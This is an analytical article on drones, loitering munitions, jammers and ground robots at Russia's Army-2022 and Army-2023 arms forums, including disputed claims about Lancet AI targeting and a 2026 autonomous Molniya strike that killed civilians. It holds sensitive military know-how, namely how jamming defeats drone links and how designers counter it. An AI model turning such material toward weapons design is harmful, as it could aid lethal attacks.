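# Drones and Autonomy at Russia's Army-2022 and Army-2023 Arms Forums

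## The forum and who came to it in wartime

The International Military-Technical Forum "Army" was Russia's main arms exhibition. The Defence Ministry held it every year from 2015 to 2024 at Kubinka, west of Moscow. It combined a trade fair, a conference, live-fire demonstrations and, in its closing days, a public festival. Two editions took place in the first eighteen months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022. Army-2022 ran from 15 to 21 August 2022, and Army-2023 from 14 to 20 August 2023. Both featured drones, ground robots and artificial intelligence prominently, and foreign governments and companies had to decide whether they wanted to be seen there.

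Most of the weapons on display came from the armed forces' own stock, according to AIN's *Army 2019* (2019), and industry supplied only 28 of the 332 platforms in that year's firing demonstration. The ministry, which hosted the forum, also bought weapons there and published most of the attendance figures, in which it had a stake.

The forum's stands, conference rooms and parked vehicles filled the Patriot Congress and Exhibition Centre, part of a military theme park owned by the armed forces. Tanks and other vehicles performed for visiting officers at the Alabino training ground, where helicopters fired rockets and cannon. Kubinka airfield hosted the aircraft display and the aerobatic teams. The defence ministry used the forum to sell arms abroad, mainly through the state exporter Rosoboronexport, and to sign contracts with Russian factories for its own troops. After February 2022 it also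 used the forum to promote the war to the Russian public, who far outnumbered the foreign buyers there.

Claims about unmanned weapons depend heavily on a few terms. A person steers a remotely controlled machine throughout, usually by radio. An automated machine follows a fixed script, such as a list of map points to fly over. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions within a task, for instance by finding its way round an obstacle. A loitering munition is a single-use drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving into a target. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it using video from its camera, viewed through goggles or on a screen. Many FPV drones carry explosives into the target. Jamming drowns out the radio signals that a drone needs for control, video or satellite navigation. By 2023 the forum had a contest for FPV pilots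 in what a Russian Ministry of Defence (2023) statement called "a complex radio-electronic environment", which presumably meant under jamming.

### Delegations and exhibitors

A delegation is a group of officials visiting on behalf of a foreign state, while an exhibitor is a company or other body that shows products. Russian officials often cited the numbers of both as evidence of the same thing, but the two numbers changed quite differently during the war.

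Army-2022 drew more countries than Russia's defence minister had forecast, but far fewer than his ministry had invited. In June 2022 the ministry invited 129 countries, and the organisers expected seven national pavilions, according to DefenseMirror's *Amidst Ukrainian War, Russia Prepares for Army 2022 Arms Trade Show* (2022). By early August Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu expected about 50 foreign defence ministries, according to DefenseMirror's *About 50 Foreign Delegations, 1500 Enterprises to Participate in Russia's Army 2022* (2022). On opening day DW's *Ukraine updates* (2022) cited Russian state media as reporting 72 delegations. The organisers' closing statement, carried in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Army 2022 International Military and Technical Forum ends its work* (2022), gave a total of 85 delegations with about 700 members. Only Belarus, Iran and China mounted national displays.

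That statement counted 1,497 exhibiting enterprises and did not separate the foreign ones. A year later, President Vladimir Putin said there had been 32 foreign exhibitors in 2022 and 82 in 2023, in an address reported in Defence Connect's *Putin welcomes military-tech cooperation in emerging multipolar world* (2023). Other totals for 2023 differed slightly. The ministry's closing figure was 83 firms, according to TASS's *Army 2023 forum outside Moscow visited by nearly 1.1 million people* (2023). In the same report, TASS, the state news agency and the forum's media partner, put the number at 85, from seven countries. The number of delegations was given as 82 on 16 August and 83 at the close. By every count, the number of foreign firms more than doubled in a year.

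The forum drew about 12 per cent fewer delegations in 2022 than in 2021, and 29 per cent fewer than in 2019. June 2019 is the fairest baseline because it was the last edition before the pandemic. AIN gives both counts for that year, and Interfax (2020) adds Shoigu's figure of nine national displays. The next two editions are poor baselines because of pandemic restrictions, which Shoigu acknowledged in New Defence Order. Strategy's *92 Foreign Delegations Attended ARMY-2020* (2020). For 2021, the organisers had announced 115 countries, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Countdown to Army 2021 begins with expectancy* (2021), but Defence Review Asia (2021) reported delegations from only 97. Travel limits probably explain part of the gap.

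Even that second comparison may be unsound, because the organisers counted delegations in two ways. In 2018 representatives of 118 states came, but Electronic Specifier's *Agreements worth $1.5bn signed at ARMY 2018* (2018) lists 65 official military delegations. The year before, TASS (2017) reported 114 countries and 66 such delegations. The 2019 figure of 120 appears to be the wider count, since Shoigu spoke of "official representatives" of 120 countries. The organisers described the 85 of 2022 as official military delegations. If both descriptions are exact, the narrower count may have risen during the war.

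| Edition | Foreign delegations | Foreign exhibitors | National displays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 118 states represented; 65 official military delegations | 84 | – | AIN; Electronic Specifier |
| 2019 | 120 | 101 | 9 | AIN; Interfax |
| 2020 | 92 | not separated from Russian firms | – | New Defence Order. Strategy |
| 2021 | 97 | firms from 12 countries, no total | – | Defence Review Asia |
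| 2022 | 85 | 32 | 3 | Aviation & Defence Universe; Defence Connect |
| 2023 | 83 | 82 to 85 | 6 | TASS; Defence Connect |

### The argument over isolation

Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov told the plenary session of Army-2023 that the foreign presence was further proof that "attempts to isolate our country are doomed to failure", as were efforts to hold back the Russian defence sector (TASS, *Army forum shows that attempts to isolate Russia are doomed to fail*, 2023). The organisers had drawn much the same conclusion in 2022, with only 32 foreign exhibitors, which suggests that the conclusion did not depend on the number of exhibitors. The British Defence Ministry took the opposite view, writing in an intelligence update on Army-2024 that international attendance "has reduced since Russia's invasion of Ukraine". UK Defence Journal (2024) quotes the update but gives no attendance figures.

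The British are right about exhibitors in 2022, when the number of foreign firms was two thirds lower than in 2019. Their case is weaker for 2023, when the number returned to about its 2018 level, though it was still below that of 2019. But the firms came from fewer countries. In 2017, three years after the first Western sanctions over Crimea, foreign exhibitors represented fourteen countries, including France, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Estonia and South Korea. In 2023 they represented seven. Six of these had national displays (Belarus, China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Vietnam), which leaves at most one other country, and the European firms were almost all gone.

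The number of high-level delegations also fell, at least at first. Shoigu counted more than 40 in 2019, and defence ministers led 34 delegations in 2021; the organisers claimed 18 high-level ones in 2022. Export sales fell more sharply. Rostec's *Rosoboronexport Signs 20 Contracts Worth €2 Billion at ARMY-2021* (2021) put that year's deals at over €2 billion. In 2022 Rosoboronexport signed two contracts worth just over $390 million, roughly a sixth as much. The timing of a few large deals can swing such totals, so the ratio is only rough evidence, but it does count against inferring strong sales from high attendance.

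Shoigu met the heads of the Chinese, Vietnamese, Mongolian and Namibian defence ministries at Army-2023, and his deputies held talks with delegations from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Iran, Mali and Burkina Faso, among others. China's pavilion had a combat drone and two air-defence missile systems, according to Atalayar's *Kremlin gathers top military commanders from allied and friendly countries in Moscow* (2023). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was using the event to pose as a "reliable and technologically advanced partner", according to Hlushchenko's *ISW on Russian government lies at Army-2023 forum* (2023). These contacts support Manturov's claim about Russia's diplomatic ties in Asia and Africa. His further claim, that sanctions had failed to hold back the arms industry, needs evidence about factories and components rather than attendance.

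Visitor totals are an even poorer guide to foreign participation. The organisers reported 1,903,536 visitors in 2022 and 1,093,285 in 2023, a fall of more than 40 per cent, while the number of foreign exhibitors more than doubled. AIN noted in 2019 that foreigners were only a fraction of about a million attendees. The 2022 figure may also include people far from Moscow, because that year's programme had 35 sites in the military districts and the Northern Fleet.

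### Contracts, import substitution and the home audience

The domestic contracts were much larger than the export deals. Two weeks before Army-2022 opened, Shoigu announced 36 of them, worth 522 billion roubles, and the closing statement put the total at over 525 billion (about $8.7 billion). In 2023 the ministry reported more than 400 billion roubles, or $4.25 billion after a steep fall in the currency. The prewar totals were more than a trillion roubles in 2019, 1.16 trillion in 2020 and 500 billion in 2021. The lower totals since 2020 don't show that Russia was buying fewer arms, because the forum is a signing ceremony for contracts that officials have already negotiated, which is how Shoigu could give their number and value in advance. Officials can also sign contracts at other times of the year.

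The factories' exhibits had changed as well. *ARMY-2022 Recap*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA (Bendett and Edmonds, 2022), relays the view of several Russia-based analysts that the forum had fewer cutting-edge systems than before and more modernised versions of weapons already in demand at the front. Russian experts interviewed by TASS, in a round-up republished by Army Recognition (2022), agreed that nothing there would transform warfare. One of them, Viktor Litovkin, considered this perfectly normal for an annual show. The CNA paper also found that import substitution, Russia's policy of replacing foreign products and components with domestic ones, was a key topic of discussion, along with the future of the industrial and high-tech workforce. Russian drones still flew with foreign parts, however, and one of the best-known exhibits of 2022 was a Chinese-made robot dog.

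For the Russian public, the war itself was part of the exhibition. *Russia Showcases New Weaponry, Captured Western Arms at Flagship Military Forum* (The Moscow Times, 2023) describes children playing inside an armoured carrier painted with the letter Z and the words "NATO won't pass", and others learning to take apart mock firearms. Loudspeakers played stories of soldiers who had distinguished themselves in Ukraine. A photography exhibition was devoted to "Ukrainian Nazism", one of the Kremlin's stated reasons for the invasion.

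The display of captured equipment was part of the same effort. The 2022 forum had also shown equipment captured in Ukraine, but in 2023 the authorities advertised Western hardware in particular, and the display appeared to include an American M777 howitzer, an Australian-made Bushmaster carrier and a French AMX-10 armoured vehicle. Shoigu told the opening ceremony that the West's widely advertised technology had proved "far from flawless". Volunteers told the reporter that only a limited number of people who had registered in advance could see the vehicles, and one man who had travelled from the northern republic of Komi went home without seeing them. In any case, three captured vehicles would prove little except that Russian troops had captured them. The same article contrasted Shoigu's claim with findings by Oryx, a Dutch project that tracks equipment through open sources. Oryx had recorded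 Russia sending more and more Soviet-era T-54, T-55 and T-62 tanks to the front after heavy losses of newer ones.

### Cancellations after 2023

The forum did not last much longer. In 2024 the ministry cut it from a week to three days, saying it wanted a businesslike event focused on the tasks of the war. The next edition was due to open on 11 August 2025, and the organisers said more than 800 companies had booked space. In July the forum, which had gone ahead even during the pandemic, disappeared from the venue's calendar without explanation. The daily *Izvestia* reported the cancellation from an anonymous source and *Kommersant* confirmed it through contacts in the defence industry, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Quietly Cancels Flagship Arms Expo* (2025).

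No new date followed, and the plan of military exhibitions for 2026 left the forum out. The government had listed it for August 2027, but an order published on 12 November 2026 removed it, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти третий год подряд не будут проводить ключевую выставку российских вооружений* (2026). The passage of the order that Shafirko (2026) quotes in *Форум "Армия-2027" исключен из плана выставок в России* removes both the forum and a helicopter show and gives no reason for either.

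Fear of Ukrainian drones is the obvious guess, though the Defence Ministry has not given it as a reason. Kubinka is close to Moscow, much of the display stood in the open, and a volunteer at Army-2023 spoke of extra security because of the high risk of drone attacks. The Moscow Times' *Russian Combat Drone Forum Postponed Over Fears of Ukrainian Attack* (2026) reports that the organisers of Dronnitsa, a yearly meeting of Russian combat drone operators in Veliky Novgorod, postponed it in August 2026, citing intelligence that Ukraine was preparing an attack with ballistic missiles and "terrorist bio-drones". Alternatively, factories busy with orders for the front may have had little to spare for foreign customers, and a show that had already lost most of its European exhibitors was perhaps no longer worth a week of the army's time.

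## Strike drones, loitering munitions and jammers

Drone makers at Army-2022 mostly offered the types Russian troops were already flying in Ukraine, or domestic substitutes for them. These offerings illustrate the shift from cutting-edge to modernised systems that Bendett and Edmonds reported. By Army-2023 the emphasis had moved to cheap strike drones, many of them from start-ups and volunteers, and to counter-drone equipment.

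### From replacements to mass production

During the 2022 forum the Defence Ministry signed contracts for more Orlan-10, Orlan-30, Eleron-3 and Orion drones, all of which Russian forces were using in Ukraine. That summer they used the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance aircraft with a range of up to 120 km, to find targets for artillery. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) describes a ministry video in which rockets struck within five minutes of the drone crew sending the coordinates. The ministry released such videos to keep up support for the war, so five minutes may be a best case. Russia needed new aircraft because it had lost most of its tactical reconnaissance and targeting drones in the first year of the war, according to the American research institute FPRI (2023).

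Two small quadcopters (drones with four rotors) shown in 2022, one made by Zala and the other called Oduvanchik ("Dandelion"), were meant to replace the Mavic, a camera drone made by the Chinese company DJI. Exhibitors also showed a foldable quadcopter that could double as a loitering munition and a design that resembled the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition. A quadcopter called Fox was meant to harass Ukrainian soldiers at night by dropping munitions near them. Bendett and Edmonds found this odd, since an army that knew where the soldiers were would do better to bomb them. Zala's KUB-E loitering munition was further along in development. Rostec (2022), the state corporation, reported that it had passed its official tests in November 2021 and received an export licence in January 2022. It could carry up to 3 kg and fly for half an hour.

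Bendett also listed the exhibits at Army-2023 in a thread. These included many FPV drones, such as the Joker series and the Lotosnik, which had a 3 kg warhead and a planned output of 500 a month. He relayed a complaint that one quadcopter, priced at 160,000 roubles (about $1,700 at the time), cost roughly three times what it should.

The Oko Design Bureau, a start-up, first attended the forum in 2023. It planned to fly its Privet-82 strike drone in a demonstration at the Alabino range, according to TASS's *Russian tech firm to unveil latest kamikaze drone at Army 2023 forum* (2023). Its larger Privet-120 had begun as a cruise missile project and was still a prototype. The company said it had a range of 200 km and a payload of 20 kg, according to DefenseMirror's *Russian Start-up to Unveil 300km Bomber Drone at ARMY 2023* (2023), although the headline gives 300 km. The article also called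 this combination of range and payload unique among the world's drones, but Russia was already launching Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drones, which flew much farther with heavier warheads.

The volunteer project Inventors for the Front also had a stand, through the ministry's Era technology park. It showed the Aqua-22, a quadcopter with a 4 kg payload, a 30 km range and a camera that could supposedly identify equipment and soldiers by itself. The project's representative admitted in TASS's *Russian tech firm shows Aqua-22 AI-based combat drone at Army forum* (2023) that camouflage might confuse the camera. Large-scale tests with the ministry had not yet taken place, so the accuracy of the recognition was unknown outside the project.

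The Lancet, Zala's best-known loitering munition, was already in mass production when Rostec announced a further increase in output around the time of the 2023 forum. A month earlier, state television had reported that production had grown as much as fifty-fold since the invasion, in a broadcast translated in MEMRI's *Russian TV Report About 'Lancet' Kamikaze Drones* (2023). The broadcast gave no starting figure, so it is hard to tell from this how many Lancets Zala was making. It showed a factory of more than 50,000 square metres in a former shopping centre, which the reporter said Zala's chief designer, Alexander Zakharov, had bought. An export version, the Lancet-E, was shown at the 2024 forum, according to Defence Connect's *Lancet-E munition, helicopters, robotic platforms debut at Russia's Army 2024 conference* (2024).

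### The large aircraft

Russian companies had also promised much larger combat drones. At Army-2022 Kronstadt, which makes the Orion, announced it was starting the final design of Grom, a "loyal wingman" meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It was also developing Sirius, a larger drone related to the Orion. Sukhoi's project was the S-70 Okhotnik, a jet-powered stealth aircraft weighing more than 20 tonnes.

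In April 2021 a senior official of Russia's Military-Industrial Commission said the air force would receive its first production Okhotnik by 2024, according to Shephard Media's *Russia looks ahead to 2024 for Okhotnik rollout*. Instead, one of the prototypes was lost over Ukraine in October 2024. Jennings's *Ukraine conflict* describes footage that appears to show a Russian crewed fighter shooting it down. The drone had reportedly gone out of control and drifted towards Ukrainian lines, according to Großwald's *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik*. Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage. An Okhotnik reappeared fifteen months later, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia's $15 million stealth drone is back* estimates that Russia has built only about four and that the loss left one able to fly.

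Kronstadt ran into financial trouble. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's drone giant Kronshtadt faces bankruptcy as sanctions and strikes bite* cites reports that creditors' claims against it had reached a billion roubles by May 2025. In March 2026 a supplier filed a bankruptcy petition over an unpaid court award of 9.2 million roubles, UNITED24 Media reported. That is about $110,000, a surprisingly small debt for a flagship manufacturer to leave unpaid. The parent group lost 4.6 billion roubles in 2025 and blamed high interest rates, according to www1.ru's *Drone manufacturer "Orion" suffered a loss of 4.6 billion rubles* (2026). But it also lent the drone subsidiary 16 billion roubles, so the owners had not given up on it.

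Grom's fate is unclear. Evidence about Sirius conflicts. Euromaidan Press lists it with the Orion among the drones that Russia has used heavily since February 2022, but FPRI found in late 2023 that Russia had still been unable to deploy advanced combat drones. In September 2025, Russian forces were using the Orlan-10 in a new role, carrying loitering munitions closer to their targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

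### How jamming breaks the link

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video, and many larger drones also need signals from navigation satellites. A jammer can disrupt these signals without damaging the drone. It transmits noise on the same frequencies, strong enough at the receiver to hide the real signal.

Whether a jammer can break a pilot's control of a drone depends largely on distance. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a pilot is 5 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 m from it, the jammer's noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. An attacking drone usually flies away from its pilot and towards any jammer protecting the target, so control tends to fail just before impact. Flying low also weakens the link because hills, trees and buildings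 block the signal. In August 2023, a Kyiv Independent reporter watched a Ukrainian pilot's video break up as the drone neared its target and return when the drone climbed, which suggests that terrain was at least part of the problem.

Several of the counter-drone exhibits in Bendett's 2023 thread used this geometry. The Triton jammer was mounted on a tank, which put the noise right beside the target. Anti-drone rifles typically send the noise in a narrow beam that a soldier can aim. The Russian group PPSh Lab showed counter-drone equipment, and Iran brought electronic warfare systems, a general term for devices that detect, jam or deceive an enemy's signals. The thread also included 23 mm shells with controlled detonation. These burst at a chosen point in flight and throw fragments at a drone, so they work whether or not the drone has a radio link.

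Drone designers can counter jamming in several ways, some of which need no autonomy. They can change frequencies, which may be what the Aqua-22's representative meant by the "irregular frequencies" that supposedly made it immune to jamming. They can use a second drone as a relay to shorten the distance the signal has to travel. Or they can replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia later used FPV drones on such cables to help control the roads into several towns in Donetsk region, where the Ukrainians hung nets over the highways.

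The remaining option is to move work from the pilot to the drone. Motion sensors can estimate the drone's position without satellites, and a camera can correct their growing errors by comparing the ground with stored images. In the last seconds of an attack, terminal guidance can take over. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and image recognition keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. This covers the part of the flight when jamming is strongest, and it is a much easier task for software than searching a landscape for a target.

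At Army-2023, jammers seem to have been ahead of the drones designed to resist them. Bendett's thread mentions quadcopters from Kotlin-Novator that could supposedly resist jamming and navigate by themselves, but they had not reached the troops. Tank crews also relied on physical protection, and the Kyiv Post (2024) described armoured vehicles under anti-drone cages, boxes and nets at the following year's forum.

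### Does the Lancet choose its own targets?

Zala had a history of bold claims about artificial intelligence. In March 2022 *WIRED* reported the company's claim that an earlier munition, the KUB-BLA, could use AI to identify targets. The American think tank CSIS responded sceptically in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*.

Zakharov went further in the July 2023 broadcast, saying that the company had run "combat experiments" with the Lancet "without human participation". He said a person set only the area of attack and, if desired, the type of target. The drone then searched for armoured vehicles or artillery and used a list of values to choose between targets, so it would attack a radar rather than a tank if it saw both. Zakharov denied that this was intelligence because it relied on algorithms and rules, but a drone that chooses its target by rule is still autonomous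 within its task by the usual definition.

In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a study for the Institute for Science and International Security, Faragasso reviewed published images and accounts of downed Lancets. The parts included a Jetson TX2, a compact computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image recognition on board; a satellite navigation module from the Swiss firm u-blox; and an electric motor of a Czech type that hobbyists use in model aircraft. Some images showed tape over the motor's logo. Faragasso could trace only the power source to a Russian company, although Zala said that it made the airframe and camera itself.

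A computer's capability doesn't show what software it runs, and Faragasso's wording varies. In the key findings, Faragasso credits the module with enabling the drone to seek and track objects autonomously. Faragasso writes more cautiously in the technical discussion that designers can program such a module to spot possible targets and pass the information to a ground operator. The study also describes a crew of two who launch and control the drone, which fits either description.

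Combat footage suggests that the Lancet has terminal guidance, with the operator choosing a target and the drone tracking it. In a video described in Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone*, the operator holds an object inside a large square on the screen. A green border then appears with the words "target acquired", and the crosshair stays on the object until the strike. Other videos show the recognition failing, with missed attacks or hits on unintended targets, according to DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* (2024). A Ukrainian air defence soldier told the Kyiv Independent that the Lancet "sees the silhouette from far away" even when equipment is hidden in bushes, but an observer on the ground cannot tell whether the software or an operator watching the video has spotted the equipment.

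The claim that electronic warfare could not affect the Lancet was also too strong. Zakharov argued that the drone was safe because its computing was on board. Onboard computing would protect image processing, but not the operator's radio link. Faragasso found no dedicated anti-jamming unit, only the protection built into the u-blox module, though this had coped well with Ukrainian jamming. The Ukrainian General Staff thought electronic measures useful enough to issue recommendations on them in February 2023.

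Zala's more recent statements about the Lancet are narrower. According to Balakirev's *Zala*, the company said in June 2026 that the munition could finish an attack without a person if the link broke. This describes terminal guidance but does not specify who picked the target. Two months later, a Russian operator said in Mironov (2026), *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*, that a Zala reconnaissance drone hovers over the target and relays the signal for the Lancet, which crews had guided "literally to the ground". Crews would hardly need a relay all the way down if they routinely let the Lancet choose the target. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no real confirmation of the 2023 AI claims beyond promotion, though that year's experiments may well have happened.

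### Onboard recognition by 2026

The Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheaper, simple fixed-wing drone, provides stronger evidence of machines choosing their own targets. Ukrainian specialists say that Russia tested an autonomous version over Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. They found Nvidia's newer Jetson Orin module inside. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists several other weapons in which the same module had turned up, but the evidence about what it does is much better for some than for others.

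| Weapon | What investigators found | What the evidence supports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Jetson TX2; radio link to an operator | Image processing on board; independent target choice disputed | Faragasso |
| V2U strike drone | Jetson Orin in a Chinese mini-computer; mobile-network link | Object recognition and automatic guidance | Militarnyi |
| Shahed-136 variant, June 2025 | Jetson Orin; camera and video guidance | Terminal guidance or automatic target choice | Militarnyi |
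| S-71M cruise missile | Jetson Orin | Possible use of AI, function unknown | Militarnyi |
| Molniya, test version | Jetson Orin; no antenna; target types listed in the code | Final target chosen without an operator | Militarnyi |

On 6 July 2026 one of these Molniyas exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, explains why Ukrainian experts think no person chose the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. One unencrypted module held images of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the system had been trained to attack.

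An operator had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was to find a propane tank by itself. It never reached the station because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to steer round a nearby building. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

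All three outlets rely on the same newspaper investigation, which depended on Ukrainian officials and specialists. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own but could not vouch for the software. The missing antenna is the most persuasive detail, because without one nobody could have approved the target at the last moment. A drone flying to a fixed point could also do without a link, but it would have no use for a list of objects to recognise. Even so, a person had picked the petrol station, and the drone could select only from what it found there. Meduza describes such systems as experimental on both sides, and Ukraine has been testing its own in Crimea. Only terminal guidance is used on a large scale.

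Zala is now selling more onboard processing. Its Arsenal system, announced in November 2026, searches for, classifies and tracks objects in video and thermal images, and finds its position without satellites by day or night. According to Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026), it also displays the speed, size and distance of moving objects on a screen, which implies that someone is still expected to watch. The company says Arsenal fits all Zala drones, but has offered no test results.

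Jammers like those shown at Army-2023 are much less useful against a drone that flies without a radio link. After debris from a Lancet fell in central Kyiv, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman said in TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* that a drone searching for a stored image has no control signal to jam, so Ukraine has to shoot it down. Such a drone also escapes detectors that work by picking up radio transmissions. Radar can still find it, but Russia has begun to fit some Geran-2 drones, its version of the Shahed-136, with seekers that home in on Ukrainian radars and air-defence systems, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026).

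## The armed robot dog and the other ground robots

On the first day of Army-2022, the state news agency RIA Novosti published a video of a four-legged robot with an anti-tank rocket launcher on its back. The launcher was an RPG-26, a disposable tube that fires one rocket. The robot's developer, a little-known engineering company called Machine Intellect, named it the M-81, according to The Moscow Times (2022). The company told RIA Novosti that the robot could aim and shoot, carry weapons, scout, patrol and mark targets. It said the robot could also walk through rubble and deliver medicine in a disaster area.

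### A consumer robot under a black cloth

Journalists quickly identified the M-81 as a Go1, a consumer robot that the Chinese company Unitree sold for $2,700 and up. A black cloth hid most of the body, but the octagonal head and front cameras matched the Go1, according to The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog* (2022). The War Zone's *Russia's Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022) also compared the silver colour and proportions.

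The Insider found that Machine Intellect had registered only in April 2022, at an ordinary apartment building in St Petersburg. Four months before the forum was very little time to design a walking robot, and the Go1 had already been on sale for over a year. The timing doesn't prove where the robot came from, though, and the identification depends on appearance alone. The company could have settled the question by removing the cloth that covered the robot, but it did not comment on the resemblance. Overt Defense's *Russia's New Robot Dog, M-81, is Based on a Commercial Chinese Robot* (2022) suggested a kinder explanation, that the developer was using the Go1 as a testbed.

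One of The Insider's practical objections was wrong. It put the weight of a loaded RPG-26 at 4.7 kg, too much for a robot that carries up to 3 kg. The Russian industry specifications in Army Recognition's *Russian defense industry RPG rocket-propelled grenade launchers and rounds* give 2.9 kg, as does Modern Firearms' *RPG-26 rocket-propelled antitank grenade (Russia)* for the complete weapon. Unitree's datasheet rates the standard Go1 at 3 kg and the education version at 5 kg, while its product page allows the standard models about 4 kg, with a limit of about 10 kg. A standard Go1 could therefore carry a loaded launcher, though the sight and mount would probably push the load past the 3 kg rating.

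The other objections are stronger. The Insider reported that the specifications gave a battery life of up to four hours, but customers reported 30 minutes to a couple of hours. The customers were about right, since the datasheet gives one to two hours for the robot and its four-hour figures are for the hand-held controllers. The Russian importer recommended walking the robot only "in sunny weather" because it was poorly protected from moisture and dust. Hackers had found a way to immobilise it with a small radio device.

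The video shows the M-81 walking, turning and lying down, all of which an operator could have controlled remotely. It doesn't show the robot firing, finding a target or avoiding an obstacle. The War Zone doubted that the robot could aim the launcher remotely or withstand the shock of firing, although the RPG-26 has fairly mild recoil. Bloggers who mounted guns on a Go1 found that the recoil could knock it over, but they didn't try a rocket launcher, which lets most of the blast out through the back of the tube.

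The Go1 has some autonomy. It can walk beside a person who carries a radio tag, and the better-equipped versions have slightly more computing power than the Nvidia module found in Lancets. But being able to follow a person does not necessarily mean it can cross a battlefield, much less identify a tank.

### Driving and targeting

Autonomous driving and autonomous targeting are separate abilities. A robot that drives itself has to work out its position, detect obstacles and choose a route. Autonomous targeting means recognising possible targets and deciding which to attack. A supply robot only needs to drive, while a remotely driven vehicle could in principle carry a gun that picked its own targets. A targeting error can kill civilians or the army's own soldiers, while the usual result of a driving error is a lost vehicle. Most of the exhibitors' claims about ground robots in 2022 and 2023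 concerned driving.

The most heavily armed ground robot at Army-2022 was a version of the BMP-3, an infantry fighting vehicle with a 100 mm gun and a 30 mm cannon. Rostec said it had "robotized" the functions of the driver and gunner. This appears to mean remote control rather than autonomous targeting. Army Recognition's *Russia introduces Prometheus system to turn military vehicles into remotely controlled robots* (2023) describes soldiers controlling the vehicle from a portable console or a control post. A crew could still operate it from inside. In December 2023 Rostec's head, Sergei Chemezov, said the vehicle was still in testing and would go to Ukraine if it passed, according to Army Recognition's *Russia to test unmanned BMP-3 Sinitsa IFV in Ukraine*.

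The truck maker Ural showed a robotic lorry with visual recognition software, meant for remote control and autonomous operation in dangerous areas. Bendett and Edmonds also list a combat robot called Bogomol ("Praying Mantis") and a supply robot called Platforma-Mule, but do not describe either as autonomous. The underwater vehicles shown in 2022 included the Surrogat, which can imitate a submarine in exercises, and the Klavesin-2R, which has a range of 150 km and can work autonomously or by acoustic remote control.

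A month before Army-2023, Rostec introduced Prometheus, a kit of software and hardware that converts existing vehicles to remote control. Rostec said converted vehicles would follow set coordinates, assess the best routes and get past obstacles using cameras. Following coordinates is automation, while choosing a route is autonomy, and Rostec said it was still working toward both. The Prometheus vehicle it announced for the forum, however, was the Shmel, a small mine-clearing machine with no cabin that an operator controls remotely, according to Rostec's *High-Precision Systems will demonstrate upgraded Shmel demining robot at the Army-2023* (2023).

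The Marker, an experimental combat robot, had the strongest claim to autonomous driving because its developers had worked on machine vision for years. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (Bendett, 2024) cites two state media reports from the week of Army-2023. According to one, the Marker had learned to navigate in fog and smoke, which can blind ordinary cameras. According to the other, it had learned to shoot faster and more accurately than a human, though a robot could do this while a person still chose every target.

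| Robot | Shown | Driving | Weapons | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic BMP-3 | 2022 | Remote control | Fired remotely | Prototype, in tests at end of 2023 | Army Recognition |
| Ural truck | 2022 | Remote and autonomous modes claimed | None reported | Exhibit, no test reported | Bendett and Edmonds |
| Bogomol | 2022 | Not specified | Combat robot, control not specified | Exhibit, no test reported | Bendett and Edmonds |
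| Platforma-Mule | 2022 | Not specified | None reported | Exhibit, no test reported | Bendett and Edmonds |
| Prometheus kit | 2023 | Remote control; route choice planned | Depends on the vehicle | Fitted to the Shmel; autonomy in development | Army Recognition |
| Marker | 2023 | Autonomous, by machine vision | Faster aiming claimed | Prototype | Bendett |
| Zubilo | 2023 | Uncrewed; soldiers wanted more autonomy | 23 mm gun, shown without sights | Prototype; army trials in 2024 | Army Recognition; www1.ru |
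| Uran-6 | 2023 | Remote control | None; clears mines | Order | Bendett |

The Uran-6 was the only one of these machines that the army was clearly both ordering and using. Bendett notes that Russian troops used it only in areas they had already cleared of ground and air threats.

### What a robot should do when it loses its signal

The Zubilo ("Chisel") is an armoured vehicle on a KamAZ lorry chassis that can carry 2.7 tonnes. Its maker, Remdizel, meant it to bring ammunition and supplies to assault teams, and it could also charge their radios and drones. Soldiers who tested it wanted it to stop or return when it lost its signal, because a vehicle of that size that kept following its last command could easily run into a trench full of friendly troops.

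The military had found an earlier prototype's autonomy too limited, according to Army Recognition's *Military Testing of the Unmanned Zubilo Platform* (2023). The Russian word for autonomy can also mean how long a vehicle runs without refuelling, so the complaint may have been about that instead. Remdizel took the vehicle back to the factory to work mainly on its electronics. www1.ru (2024) reported that the armed forces had begun testing it by July 2024 and that the engineering troops were interested.

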